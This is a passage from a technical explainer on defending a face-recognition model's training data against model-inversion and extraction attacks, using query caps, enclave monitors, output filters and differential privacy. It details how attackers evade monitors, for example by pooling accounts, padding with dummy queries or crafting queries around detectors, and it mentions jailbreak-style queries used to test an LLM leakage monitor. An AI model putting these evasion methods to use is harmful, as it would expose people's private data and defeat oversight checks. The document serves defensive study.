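An attacker can also skip the first stage by downloading a surrogate that someone else trained on the company's answers. A cap of 3,000 queries, which would otherwise block SMILE, then allows three reconstructions.

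LOKT's 12.66 million queries cover everyone the model recognises. It needs fewer queries than full runs of BREP-MI once the attacker targets more than about 211 people. For an attacker who wants only Anna, 12.66 million queries would be far too many, but on a model that recognises 1,000 people they average under 13,000 per person.

### Limits go out of date

A company that studied RLBMI in 2023 might have capped each account at 30,000 queries, safely under even the 40,000-query version of the attack. In 2025, SMILE could reconstruct 27 people within that cap.

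Not every new attack uses fewer queries, and LOKT used millions to gain accuracy. But a limit has to stop the working attack that needs the fewest queries, and that minimum can drop without much warning. It can even drop without new research, since RLBMI needs half as many queries if the attacker never repeats one.

So the company needs a way to lower the limit after releasing the model. If it hands out queries in small batches with each key release, it can apply the new limit at the next key release. A laptop that received its whole allowance at setup keeps the old limit while it stays offline.

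### Multiple accounts

Every limit so far applies to one account, but an attacker can open several. With a lifetime cap of L queries per account, an attacker using SMILE needs Q(N) / L accounts, rounded up.

| Cap per account | Accounts to reconstruct 1 person | Accounts to reconstruct 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 53 |
| 100 | 35 | 525 |
| 10 | 350 | 5,250 |

An attacker can split the work among several accounts with almost no extra effort. The 2,500 faces of the first stage don't depend on one another, so any account can send any of them. The 1,000 queries of the final search must run in order, but the attacker can switch accounts between queries. Privacy budgets that a service tracks per account have the same problem, because an attacker can pool the answers from several accounts.

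To be safe against A colluding accounts, the company would have to give each one fewer than 3,500 / A queries. Ten accounts could have 349 each, and 525 accounts could have six each. A single limit across all accounts would in theory stop them from pooling enough queries, but 200 employees who each unlock a laptop ten times a day would use 3,500 queries in less than two days.

The number of accounts an attacker can get matters more than the exact cap, and it varies a lot with the deployment. If the company issues accounts only to its own laptops and caps each at 1,000 queries, a thief needs to steal four laptops to reconstruct Anna's face. Her colleagues could pool their laptops more easily, but they already know what she looks like. A public service that gives an account to anyone with an email address has no real limit.

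### Tying an account to something scarce

The company can make extra accounts harder to open by tying each one to something that is difficult to get in quantity. An enclave helps because it can check for proof that the user has this thing before answering, and the person running the machine can't remove the check.

The simplest defence is to charge for each account, because a tenth of a cent per query is too little to deter an attacker. With a cap of 100 queries per account and a $10 sign-up fee, the cost of SMILE's attack on Anna rises from $3.50 to about $350, while an honest customer pays $10 once. But the fee also deters casual users, and an attacker using stolen cards doesn't pay it. Card details may still let the company connect accounts that share a card or billing address.

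Attested hardware ties the account to a physical processor. If each chip gets one allowance of 1,000 queries, an attacker needs four machines, which would cost $2,000 at $500 each. This works only if the company checks which chip signed each attestation quote, since an attacker could otherwise use one broken processor to pose as any number of customers. Honest users with older or unsupported computers can't use the service, and someone who buys a second-hand laptop may find that the previous owner has used up its allowance. A fixed chip identity also lets the company link everything a customer does on that machine.

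Verified identities, such as those confirmed by a passport check at sign-up, are the hardest of these for an attacker to obtain in large numbers, because the attacker has to recruit real people or forge documents. The check also shuts out customers who have no suitable document or don't want to show one. It usually needs a photograph of the customer's face, so a company that adopts it to protect the faces in its training data must then protect its customers' photographs too. The company can reduce that risk by deleting each photograph after the check and keeping only a record that the person already has an account.

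## Can a monitor inside the enclave recognise an inversion attempt?

A query limit applies equally to a photograph of Anna at her desk and a face generated by an attacker's program. Code in the enclave can also examine the queries and refuse to answer when they look like part of an attack. Researchers have built several monitors that do this, but tested them on attacks other than inversion. Some tests used model stealing, one used reverse engineering of a model's design, and others used searches for adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people notice nothing but a classifier mislabels them.

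### PRADA

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) looks for signs of model stealing in the distances between one customer's queries. An honest customer sends varied pictures, and the distances between them roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). In the attacks the paper studies, the attacker makes many new queries by changing old ones by a controlled amount, so a few distances recur often.

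PRADA handles each query as follows:

1. The model classifies the new picture, say as "Anna".
2. PRADA measures the distance from the new picture to every picture in the growing set for "Anna", a selection of this customer's earlier queries with the same label. It records the smallest distance.
3. If that distance is above a threshold, the picture joins the growing set. The threshold is the mean of the smallest distances in the set minus their standard deviation, and it never falls. Near-copies of earlier pictures stay out, which saves memory.
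4. Once the customer has sent more than 100 queries, PRADA drops extreme distances and tests whether the rest fit a normal distribution. A poor fit raises an alarm.

The measure of fit is the Shapiro-Wilk statistic:

W = (Σ aᵢ · x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the recorded distances in order of size, x̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ are derived from the values a normal distribution would produce. W lies between 0 and 1, and PRADA raises the alarm when W falls below a threshold δ that the company chooses. Hanzlik and colleagues describe the test as checking whether the set keeps growing, as it does with honest queries but mostly does not with attack queries. In Juuti and colleagues' algorithm, though, the alarm depends on the distances.

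With δ at 0.96, PRADA caught two stealing attacks on a model that reads handwritten digits after 120 and 130 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a traffic-sign model, with δ at 0.87, it caught three of four attacks, again with no false alarms.

Catching the fourth attack required a δ of 0.94, which caused many false alarms on one kind of honest traffic, sets of 30 photographs of the same road sign taken as a car approaches it. A door camera that photographs Anna several times as she walks up would produce similar sequences.

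An attacker who knows the algorithm and δ can add dummy queries until the distances look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes three to ten dummy queries for each useful one. The true number is probably higher, because they calculated the distances the attacker would need but didn't create the images, and several simple ways of creating them failed. If an inversion attacker needed the same proportion of dummy queries, SMILE would need 14,000 to 38,500 queries for one face instead of 3,500. Even a monitor that an attacker can evade might therefore make a lifetime cap on queries more effective.

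Some stealing attacks get past PRADA without padding. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that PRADA flagged none of 300,000 synthetic images sent to a digit model. *D-ADD* (2025) attributes such failures to PRADA's assumption that a malicious account mixes pictures from clearly different sources, such as real photographs and altered copies. An attacker who uses only one source doesn't fit that assumption. Spreading the queries over several accounts also evades PRADA, because it examines each customer separately.

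### Monitors inside MLCapsule

Hanzlik and colleagues put PRADA into MLCapsule and measured only the delay. They used a growing set of 3,000 pictures, which corresponds to about 5,000 honest queries.

| Pictures | Added delay per query | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Small (handwritten digits, CIFAR) | about 35 ms | 4 to 13.5 times |
| Larger (traffic signs) | almost 2 seconds | 5 times |

Most of the work is comparing the new picture with every stored one, so the delay grows as the customer uses the model. Loading the stored pictures took under a tenth of a second for up to 45 MB, but the time rose sharply beyond that because the enclave had only 90 MB of working memory.

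A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150 KB uncompressed, so 90 MB would hold roughly 600. The company would have to store shrunken copies or short numerical summaries. Newer server enclaves have far more memory, but the comparisons still take time.

Hanzlik and colleagues also built a monitor that judges each query separately. It targets a reverse-engineering attack that sends specially crafted images and infers the target network's design from the answers. They trained a small network on 4,500 crafted images and 4,500 ordinary handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In a test, the monitor caught all 500 crafted images and refused none of the 500 ordinary ones. The check added 0.8 milliseconds.

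They warn that the attack was not designed to avoid detection, and that a future version could be much harder to detect. The monitor had also been trained on the same kind of crafted images, whereas a company can't collect examples of an attack that nobody has published.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A search for an adversarial example usually sends the model thousands of slightly altered versions of one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a monitor that looks for this repetition. A separate network turns each query into a short list of numbers, and the monitor flags the query if the average distance from its list to the most similar lists in the monitor's history is too small. The threshold is set so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of the model's own training images if they arrived as queries.

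*Blacklight* (2020) points out two weaknesses of this design. The network that summarises the images is hard to train for large image collections, and the monitor clears its history after each detection to save computation, so an attacker can carry on from several accounts. Blacklight replaces the network with hashes of short runs of pixels in each image, and compares a sample of these hashes with those of all earlier queries from every account. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that defences of this type cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

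That result did not hold against attackers who knew about the monitor. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes OARS, an attack that adjusts its queries until the monitor no longer classes them as similar. Catching these queries requires a looser definition of "similar", which also flags more honest customers. Other attacks got past Blacklight by altering patterns across the whole image, and Lee and colleagues added a simple one of their own.

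Their explanation is that every practical monitor takes a shortcut. The comparison a designer would like to make finds the most similar pair of windows (small patches) in two pictures x and y:

D(x, y) = min over windows x′ in x and y′ in y of d(x′, y′)

Here d is an ordinary distance between two patches. Running the full comparison on every pair of pictures takes too long, so monitors compare hashes or a random sample of windows. An attacker can look for pictures that are close under the full comparison but far apart under the shortcut.

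Lee and colleagues respond by using secret random values in the hashing. An enclave helps keep them secret, because on a customer's laptop they would otherwise sit in ordinary memory. The enclave can't hide the detection method if the company publishes its code so that customers can check what they are running. An attacker could then practise against their own copy of the monitor, though without the secret values.

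Their monitor's second check examines the order of the model's answers. Honest queries, such as frames from a security camera, may look nearly identical, but the scores for each don't depend on the scores before it. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores are related over time. With both checks, the monitor found every attack sequence in the main experiments and raised false alarms on at most 6% of honest ones. Competing monitors found 97% of attack sequences and raised false alarms on up to 42% of honest ones. If the company checked one sequence of queries from each of its 200 employees, the monitor would still flag about 12 honest people at a 6% false alarm rate.

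The monitor also withstood OARS, but Lee and colleagues ran these tests themselves, and Blacklight looked strong too before others designed attacks around it.

### Would these monitors catch an inversion attack?

Nobody appears to have published a test of a query monitor against model inversion. *Model Inversion Attacks*, a 2024 survey by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, groups the defences into cleaning or replacing training data, making the model depend less on the details of its inputs, masking features, and altering outputs. Query monitoring is not among them. The rest of this section is therefore inferred from how the attacks work.

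| Attack | Queries resemble one another? | Queries depend on earlier answers? | Generated faces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREP-MI | yes, variations on one face | yes | yes |
| SMILE, first 2,500 queries | no, random faces | no | yes |
| SMILE, last 1,000 queries | yes, variations on one face | yes | yes |
| Network trained on answers to public photographs | no | no | no |

Blacklight might miss BREP-MI, the label-only attack, even though BREP-MI looks like the easiest to catch because it sends hundreds of batches of variations on one face. A face generator redraws the whole picture each time, so two similar faces may share few runs of pixels, whereas an adversarial search leaves most of a picture nearly unchanged. A monitor that uses a face-recognition network to compare faces should do better.

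However, honest use also produces many pictures of one face. If Anna sends ten photographs of herself a day to unlock her laptop, a face-based comparison would rate them all as similar. The monitor could distinguish her from an attacker by the order of the scores. Hers rise and fall with the light and the angle of her head, while an attacker's should tend to rise because the search builds on the faces that scored well. The monitor can use the full confidence vector for this, even when the customer receives only a name, because the model and the monitor both run inside the enclave.

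*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes another way to tell attack queries from honest ones, which is to link each query to the earlier ones it resembles and examine the shape of the resulting graph. Attack queries form one dense cluster, while honest pictures of the same thing form several looser ones because they differ in, for example, viewing angle. The paper tested this on adversarial examples, but an inversion search around one generated face might also form a dense cluster.

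SMILE largely avoids both kinds of check, because its first 2,500 faces are random and most of its search runs on the attacker's own machine. A monitor might recognise the final 1,000 queries, but by then the attacker has the surrogate and a first reconstruction of Anna's face, so blocking the account would prevent only the refinement. Li and colleagues' label-only version, which attacks whoever is easiest to expose, has no final search to detect.

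According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), model-stealing monitors such as PRADA work well against large numbers of structured queries but may fail against attackers who imitate ordinary use. The queries in SMILE's first stage have little structure for such monitors to detect.

#### Detecting generated faces

The faces in SMILE's first stage all come from a generator. *Model-Guardian* (2025) presents a monitor for model stealing that judges whether each picture is synthetic. It recognised 98.43% of images from generative adversarial networks, the type of generator many inversion attacks use, and 97.00% of images from diffusion models. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest queries.

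Of the published tests, this one is closest to what an inversion monitor would have to do. If the company refused flagged pictures and the 98.43% figure also held for inversion queries, an attacker would need about 223,000 attempts to get 3,500 answers, far more than any reasonable cap would allow. A door camera handling 800 pictures a day from honest users could wrongly refuse up to 16 of them, though most people would only need to stand in front of the camera again.

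The figure may not carry over, because an attacker can choose a generator that is new to the monitor or process the faces to hide the generator's traces. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) suggests filtering synthetic data as a defence against several attacks, including inversion, but warns that an attacker can offset the filtering by generating more data. A query cap that also counts refused queries would limit these extra attempts.

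An attacker can also send real photographs of strangers. Zhou and colleagues list a 2019 attack that uses public pictures as queries and trains a network to turn the model's answers back into images. One such attack did badly in Kahla and colleagues' tests, but newer versions work better. *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (2024) describes one that converts answers into inputs for a face generator, and claims higher accuracy than the reinforcement-learning attack RLBMI with 99% fewer queries. Fewer queries also give a monitor less data for recognising the attack.

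#### Using what the company knows about honest use

A company may do better with rules that suit its own service than with a general monitor. Anna's laptop should mostly receive pictures of Anna. SMILE's first stage would send 2,500 faces that the model would label as many different employees, probably with low confidence because none of the faces is an employee's. An enclave that locks after 20 answers in a row naming someone else would stop the attack early and rarely inconvenience Anna.

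The same rule is useless at the front door, where everyone in the company passes the camera. The operator of a public service would have even more trouble, since they know little about what customers will send. Some monitors also need to observe traffic for a long time before they have a reliable baseline for normal use.

#### One customer or all of them

An enclave on a laptop can examine only that laptop's queries. If ten employees pool their query allowances, each laptop receives a tenth of the attack's queries, which may be too few to raise an alarm. A server can compare queries from every account, as Blacklight does. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies this approach to language models. It looks for model stealing as a weak shift across a window of traffic, which may include many users, because each query may look normal on its own.

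Pooling works better for attacks that use many queries. SMILE's 3,500 queries would be 0.35% of the traffic if they were spread over a million honest ones. The server also has to store its customers' photographs or fingerprints of them, which creates another privacy problem.

### Filters for memorised text

A language model can reveal a whole memorised paragraph in one answer, so it makes more sense to monitor the model's answers than the user's queries.

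The simplest filter looks for exact matches with the private training text. The company divides that text into overlapping runs of, say, ten words and stores a fingerprint of each run. Before an answer leaves the enclave, the filter fingerprints it the same way and blocks it if any run matches. Ten million words of private text would need about 80 MB at eight bytes per fingerprint. The fingerprints are worth keeping in the enclave, because anyone who steals them can check whether a guessed sentence was in the training data.

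Exact matching misses some leaks. A user can ask the model to translate the passage, change a few words or spell out a name letter by letter, and none of the ten-word runs will match. A short fact, such as a patient's name and diagnosis, can leak without ten matching words. Matching shorter runs would catch more of these leaks but also block common phrases.

Refusals can also leak information. Suppose an attacker has a paragraph that may come from a private report and asks the model to repeat it. If the filter blocks the answer, the attacker learns that the paragraph was probably in the training data, so the filter has made membership inference easier. The company can reduce this risk by rewriting flagged answers instead of refusing them, but a careful attacker may still notice that the text has changed.

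Duddu and He measured how much a literal match can miss, though for text in the user's prompt instead of training data. They gave three language models documents containing sensitive details, then asked questions designed to make the models describe the details or spell them out. Literal matching found leaks in 22% of one model's answers, while another language model acting as judge found them in 49%. The gaps for the other two models were smaller, at 54% against 64% and 63% against 66%.

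### The trusted model environment

Those measurements come from tests of Duddu and He's trusted model environment, which runs a language model in an enclave so that several people can use private data without showing it to one another. One person might supply a medical letter and another might ask whether the symptoms fit a certain disease. The enclave stops the server's operator from reading the letter, but the person asking could still get the model to recite it. The system therefore adds two protections:

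- Adversarial training teaches the model to withhold the sensitive details. During training, a program disturbs the model's internal calculations to make it leak, and the model learns not to.
- A monitor, which is a second language model, reads each answer and decides whether it gives away a sensitive detail. If it does, a third step rewrites the answer without the detail. If the monitor's verdict is unreadable, the system treats the answer as a leak.

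Duddu and He tested three uses: answering questions about a document, finding what several private collections have in common, and searching a private database. The table gives the share of answers that leaked a sensitive detail, counting paraphrases, as a range across the three models. Hostile queries came from two automated methods for breaking a model's restrictions, and indirect queries asked for descriptions or spellings.

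| Use | Queries | No protection | After adversarial training | With the monitor too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | hostile | 59–100% | 12–21% | 1–3% |
| Questions about a document | indirect | 49–66% | 19–34% | 2–5% |
| Comparing collections | hostile | 49–100% | 9–13% | 2–4% |
| Comparing collections | indirect | 15–64% | 10–14% | 3–4% |
| Searching a database | hostile | 80–100% | 4–23% | 0–3% |
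| Searching a database | indirect | 67–100% | 13–89% | 1–5% |

The model's leakage rose from 67% before adversarial training to 89% after it. The monitor and rewriting step brought it down to 5%, so the two protections partly compensate for each other's weaknesses.

The models lost between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points on two standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Their scores on the three tasks stayed close to those of the unprotected models, except that one model's score for comparing collections fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

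The delay is a bigger obstacle to everyday use. The models took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer questions about a document, and the monitor added 8.6 seconds. Rewriting a flagged answer took another 29.4 seconds. Handling several questions together reduced the delay per question.

The monitor's accuracy varied with the task. On document questions, it caught 93% to 98% of leaks, and almost all of its alarms were correct. The monitor missed a quarter of the leaks when one model compared collections, and almost a third of its alarms were false when another model searched a database.

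The tests may understate the leakage for two reasons. First, an automatic tool chose which details counted as sensitive, and the tests ignored anything it overlooked, as Duddu and He acknowledge. Second, the same language model, Qwen3-8B, served as both the monitor and the judge that counted paraphrased leaks, so the judge would often fail to count leaks that the monitor had missed.

The enclave adds proof that the monitor ran. It signs a record that ties the monitor's verdict to the exact answer checked, so a user or regulator can confirm that the operator did not switch the monitor off. For document questions, signing and the related measurements added about 0.1% to the running time.

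All of this protects what users put into the model, but Duddu and He did not test whether it also stops the model from revealing its training data. Their monitor works from a list of sensitive details in the documents at hand. A similar list for a whole training set would be far too long for a language model to read before every answer. The enclave could instead search the training set for the passages closest to the answer and give the monitor only those, but the search could miss a passage that the answer loosely paraphrases. The enclave would also have to hold the private training text as well as the model.

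## When does noise added to answers give a differential privacy guarantee?

A monitor stops only the queries it detects as part of an attack. Code in the enclave can also add random noise to every answer. If the company chooses the noise correctly, it gets a differential privacy guarantee, which limits what any attack can extract from the answers, including attacks not yet invented. This requires knowing how much one training record can change an answer.

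### Why noise on an ordinary model's scores is not enough

The sensitivity of an answer is the largest change that replacing one training record could cause in it. Noise hides a record only if it is large compared with the sensitivity. The usual choice is Laplace noise, a random number z with the density

p(z) = 1/(2b) · e^(−|z|/b)

The scale b sets the typical size of the noise. If replacing a record moves the true answer by at most s, the replacement changes the probability of any noisy answer by a factor of at most e^(s/b). Setting b = s/ε therefore gives a privacy loss of ε for that answer.

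For an ordinarily trained network, nobody knows the sensitivity s. The company's model may give a photograph of Anna a score of 0.97, but the score might have been 0.96 or 0.30 if one training photograph had been different. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, note that calculating sensitivity exactly is NP-hard in general (no efficient method is known) and that tight bounds are unavailable for the kind of training deep networks need. The company can't find s by retraining the model without a few photographs and measuring the change, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible record, including those it didn't try.

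The 200 probabilities in a confidence vector sum to 1, so replacing a record can change them by at most 2 in total. This limit is crude, but it always holds. For ε = 0.01, it requires noise of scale 200 on scores between 0 and 1, which would make the answers useless. Noise of scale 0.05 might leave the answers useful, but the company could then prove only that the privacy loss from a single answer is at most 2/0.05 = 40, which is effectively no protection. Such noise may still slow an inversion attack, but only experiments can show by how much.

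Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, show when adding noise to one model's output gives differential privacy. They call a learning algorithm uniformly prediction stable with rate γ if replacing one training record never changes any prediction by more than γ. Adding Laplace noise of scale γ/ε to a prediction from such an algorithm makes that prediction ε-differentially private. Many learning algorithms aren't stable enough for this amount of noise to be tolerable.

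Some simple models are. Van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, use a known limit for linear models trained with a penalty on large weights:

sensitivity ≤ 2K / (N · λ)

Here N is the number of training records, λ is the strength of the penalty, and K is about 1.4 for the usual loss function. With 10,000 records and λ = 0.01, the sensitivity is at most 0.028. Deep networks don't satisfy the assumptions behind the formula, and even on linear models this method performed poorly in all the tests.

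### Counting the votes of many models

Dwork and Feldman get around unknown sensitivity by splitting the training data into separate shares and training an ordinary model on each. A record can then affect only the one model that saw it, however unpredictably that model reacts. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, developed this idea into PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which works with any kind of model. For the company's face classifier it would run like this:

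1. Divide the photographs into separate shares, with each photograph in exactly one share.
2. Train one model, called a teacher, on each share.
3. When a picture arrives, let every teacher vote for a name, and count the votes.
4. Add fresh Laplace noise to each count.
5. Release only the name with the highest noisy count.

In symbols, the answer to picture x is

f(x) = arg max over j of [ nⱼ(x) + Lap(2/ε) ]

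where nⱼ(x) is the number of votes for name j. Replacing one photograph changes one teacher, which at worst switches its vote from Anna to her colleague Ben. Anna's count falls by 1 and Ben's rises by 1, so the sensitivity is 2. Noise of scale 2/ε therefore gives a privacy loss of ε per query. For ε = 0.01 the scale is 200 votes, and for ε = 0.1 it is 20.

Papernot and colleagues tested an ensemble of 250 teachers with noise of scale 20. Their theorem bounds the privacy loss at ε = 0.1 per query for this noise, but their description of the experiments gives 0.05.

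| Dataset | One teacher, on average | 250 teachers with noise | One ordinary model trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 83.86% | 93.18% | 99.18% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 83.18% | 87.79% | 92.8% |

Noise of scale 200 would be almost as large as the whole vote of 250 teachers. How many teachers the company needs follows from a bound in the same paper on the chance that noise picks the wrong winner. If the leading name is Δ votes ahead of every other name and the noise has scale b, then

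Pr[wrong name] ≤ Σ (2 + Δ/b) / (4 · e^(Δ/b))

with one term in the sum for each losing name. To keep the error below 1% with 200 employees, the lead has to be about 11 times the noise scale. That is around 2,200 votes at ε = 0.01 and 220 at ε = 0.1.

Dwork and Feldman's formula for questions with two possible answers gives similar numbers. For an error rate of α, it requires 6·ln(4/α)/ε models, which is about 2,630 for a 5% error rate at ε = 0.01.

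Each of those teachers needs its own photographs of every employee, so with 2,200 teachers the company would need at least 2,200 photographs of Anna. Dwork and Feldman prove that, in the worst case, the data needed for private prediction grows in proportion to 1/ε whatever the method, so a better voting method can't remove this requirement in general.

### What many queries cost

The privacy losses of separate answers accumulate, and the simplest rule is to add them up. The advanced composition theorem gives a lower total for large numbers of queries. For T queries with a loss of ε each,

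ε_total = ε · √(2T · ln(1/δ)) + T · ε · (e^ε − 1)

The saving arises because the noise is random. Some answers make it look slightly more likely that a record was in the data and others slightly less likely, so their effects partly cancel. The first term, which grows only with the square root of T, covers these fluctuations, and δ is the small probability that they exceed it. The second term covers the small average drift in one direction.

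With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.00001 and 1,000 queries, the first term is 0.01 × √(2,000 × 11.5) = 1.52 and the second is 0.10, for a total of about 1.6.

| Queries | Simple addition, ε = 0.01 | Advanced composition, ε = 0.01 (noise scale 200) | Advanced composition, ε = 0.1 (noise scale 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.6 | 26 |
| 3,500 | 35 | 3.2 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.8 | 153 |

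Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of reconstructing a certain record from a model that was never trained on it. If the model was trained on the record, that chance is at most about 0.5% after 1,000 queries at ε = 0.01 each, and at most about 2.4% after 3,500. At ε = 0.1, the calculated limit is far above 100% for both numbers of queries, so it isn't a useful bound. The SMILE attack needs 3,500 queries to reconstruct one face, but it uses scores, which a vote doesn't release.

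Van der Maaten and Hannun's composition formula, when rearranged, gives a slightly tighter bound because it halves the second term to about T·ε²/2. At ε = 0.1, the total falls from 26 to about 20 for 1,000 queries and from 65 to about 46 for 3,500 queries, which is still far too high.

#### Charging less for easy questions

A bigger reduction comes from using the votes to calculate the total privacy loss. If 245 of 250 teachers vote for "Anna", changing one teacher almost never changes the winner, so the answer reveals very little about any record. Papernot and colleagues used this to reduce their total for 1,000 SVHN queries from about 26 to 8.19, and for 100 MNIST queries from 5.80 to 2.04. The reduced total depends on the private data, so publishing it would leak some information unless the company adds noise to it too.

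In later work, only difficult queries add to the privacy loss. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (2026) describes a noisy majority vote whose total privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of "hard" queries, those on which the models don't clearly agree. The refined version of PATE in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) can also decline to answer when the vote isn't decisive.

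This kind of accounting may suit defence against inversion, though nobody appears to have tested it. An ordinary photograph of Anna should produce a clear vote. An attacker using BREP-MI, a label-only attack, deliberately sends pictures near the boundary between two names, where teachers trained on different photographs would probably disagree, so the attacker would use up the budget much faster than an honest customer.

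*Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) proves that a system answering unlimited queries using only its original training set needs as much data as training a private model. The paper proposes a system that also learns from the queries, so it has to protect those too. A face service built this way would use its customers' photographs as further training data.

All of these totals are upper limits, so the actual leakage may be lower. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) estimated the privacy loss of PATE and three related methods by attacking them. Leakage was much lower when the attacker couldn't choose the queries, and much higher for methods that an attacker could easily manipulate by inserting training records. An inversion attacker normally chooses the queries but can't alter the training data. The audits measured privacy loss and did not attempt reconstruction.

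### One photograph or one person

The figures so far apply only to single training records, but Anna has many photographs. Under a group privacy rule that Dwork and Feldman state for private prediction, a loss of ε for one record becomes k·ε for k records, and δ becomes k·e^(ε(k−1))·δ. If five of Anna's photographs are in the training set, the total ε rises from 1.6 to 8.1 and δ from 0.00001 to about 0.03. With a hundred photographs, no guarantee remains.

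If the company put all of Anna's photographs in one teacher's share, the guarantee would cover her as a person. But only that teacher would have been trained on her photographs, so the other teachers would outvote it whenever it named her.

With other methods too, a model cannot both recognise Anna reliably and give her strong differential privacy as a person. Suppose a model trained without Anna's photographs would name her in a picture of her once in 200 times, by chance. If the guarantee covers all her photographs together, a model trained on them can name her at most e^ε times as often, plus δ. To recognise her 95% of the time, e^ε has to be at least 190, so ε has to be at least 5.2 for a single answer, which is too high for strong privacy.

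The guarantee makes more sense when each person contributes one record and the answers are about something other than those people. For example, if a model predicts a diagnosis from patients' records, removing one patient from the training data changes at most one teacher's vote, and the model can still be accurate.

### What the enclave contributes

PATE can run on an ordinary server if everyone trusts the operator, but on a customer's laptop its guarantee depends on the enclave. The teacher models have no privacy protection, and Papernot and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails if an attacker sees the teachers' weights. It would also fail if the attacker saw the raw vote counts. The enclave keeps both inside and releases only the winning name.

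The enclave also prevents the laptop's owner from switching off the noise. The random numbers have to come from inside the enclave, because the operating system could otherwise supply zeros. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) applies the same principle to private training: the enclave holds the source of randomness, and attestation lets an auditor trust that the noise-generating code ran as specified.

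Finally, the enclave enforces the budget. Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) show in *Elephants Do Not Forget* that running differential privacy code in an enclave doesn't protect the data if an attacker can reset or duplicate the stored budget. None of the systems they reviewed prevented this. Their threat model includes an analyst who colludes with the machine's operator, and on a laptop the two are the same person. Their system, ElephantDP, protects the budget much as the shared counters described earlier protect a query count. It took 1.1 to 3.2 times as long as an insecure version, with a smaller relative slowdown for complex queries.

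The vote itself may take more computation. If one model takes 20 milliseconds to check a face, 250 teachers run one after another would take five seconds, and 2,200 would take 44 seconds. The teachers could share the early layers of a public network, as in Schlögl and Böhme's split model, and train only their last layers on private photographs. The enclave would then run only those last layers once per teacher, and the guarantee would still hold because the shared layers contain nothing private.

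### Repeated queries and pooled accounts

Each answer contains fresh noise, so an attacker can send the same picture many times and average the results. If the enclave released the noisy counts themselves, noise of scale 200 would have a standard deviation of about 283 votes. The error of the average would fall to about 5 votes after 3,500 repeats and to a single vote, the effect of one record, after 80,000. Under composition, each repeat counts as a separate query, so 80,000 repeats would use up a budget of about 22. A company that stops answering at a budget of 3.2 would cut the attacker off long before that.

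PATE releases only the winning label, but an attacker can still estimate the vote counts. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that sends the same query repeatedly, records how often each label wins, and searches for the vote counts that would produce those frequencies. Against versions of PATE with Gaussian noise and total privacy budgets of 1.97 for MNIST and 4.96 for SVHN, the attack stayed within budget, and its estimates put an average of 11% and 5% of the votes, respectively, under the wrong label.

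More noise made the attack easier for a fixed number of queries. With little noise, the same label wins every time, and the attacker learns nothing about the others. With more noise, labels with fewer votes sometimes win, and how often each one wins reveals its vote count. Under PATE's accounting, many of these queries also use little of the privacy budget, so a tighter budget doesn't reliably prevent the attack.

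This doesn't break the guarantee for the training data. Wang and colleagues were concerned with what the counts reveal about the person in the query. For instance, they could use votes on income to pick out people with doctorates, because the teachers agreed less often about them. The result also matters for inversion, because the share of teachers that vote for Anna works much like a confidence score. An attacker who sees only labels could repeat each query to estimate that score. Each repeat would use up some of the budget, so the attacker might run out of queries before producing a good reconstruction of a face.

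The enclave can return the same answer whenever it receives the same picture, so an exact repeat reveals nothing new and uses none of the privacy budget. It could store past answers, or calculate the noise from a secret key and a fingerprint of the picture, which needs no storage. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker can make tiny changes to the picture that leave the votes the same but avoid the stored answer. Every picture that differs, even by one pixel, therefore has to count against the budget.

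*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, describes private prediction as having an inference budget, which limits how many predictions a user can access. Like a query cap, a separate budget for each user fails when users pool their answers. At ε = 0.01 per answer, one customer's 1,000 queries give a total privacy loss of 1.6, but ten customers who pool their answers have 10,000 queries and a total loss of 5.8. A guarantee that holds against collusion needs one budget shared by everyone who can query the model.

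That budget is small for the company, because a total of 3.2 allows the same 3,500 queries that its 200 employees would use up in less than two days. If customers share a budget, a malicious one can also use up everyone's allowance. Retraining on the same photographs doesn't restore the budget, and it shouldn't reset a query count either.

### Private training, after which queries are free

The company can instead pay the privacy cost once, during training. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training repeatedly takes a small batch of photographs and calculates the gradient, the direction in which each photograph would change the weights. DP-SGD limits the length of each photograph's gradient gₙ to a maximum ν, adds up the results, and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to ν before it updates the weights:

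g̃ = (1/|B|) · [ Σ gₙ / max(1, ‖gₙ‖/ν) + noise ]

|B| is the number of photographs in the batch. The limit ν sets a known sensitivity for each step, much as the one-vote rule does in PATE. Anything calculated from the finished weights has the same guarantee, so the company can answer any number of queries without a budget. The guarantee also holds if the weights are stolen.

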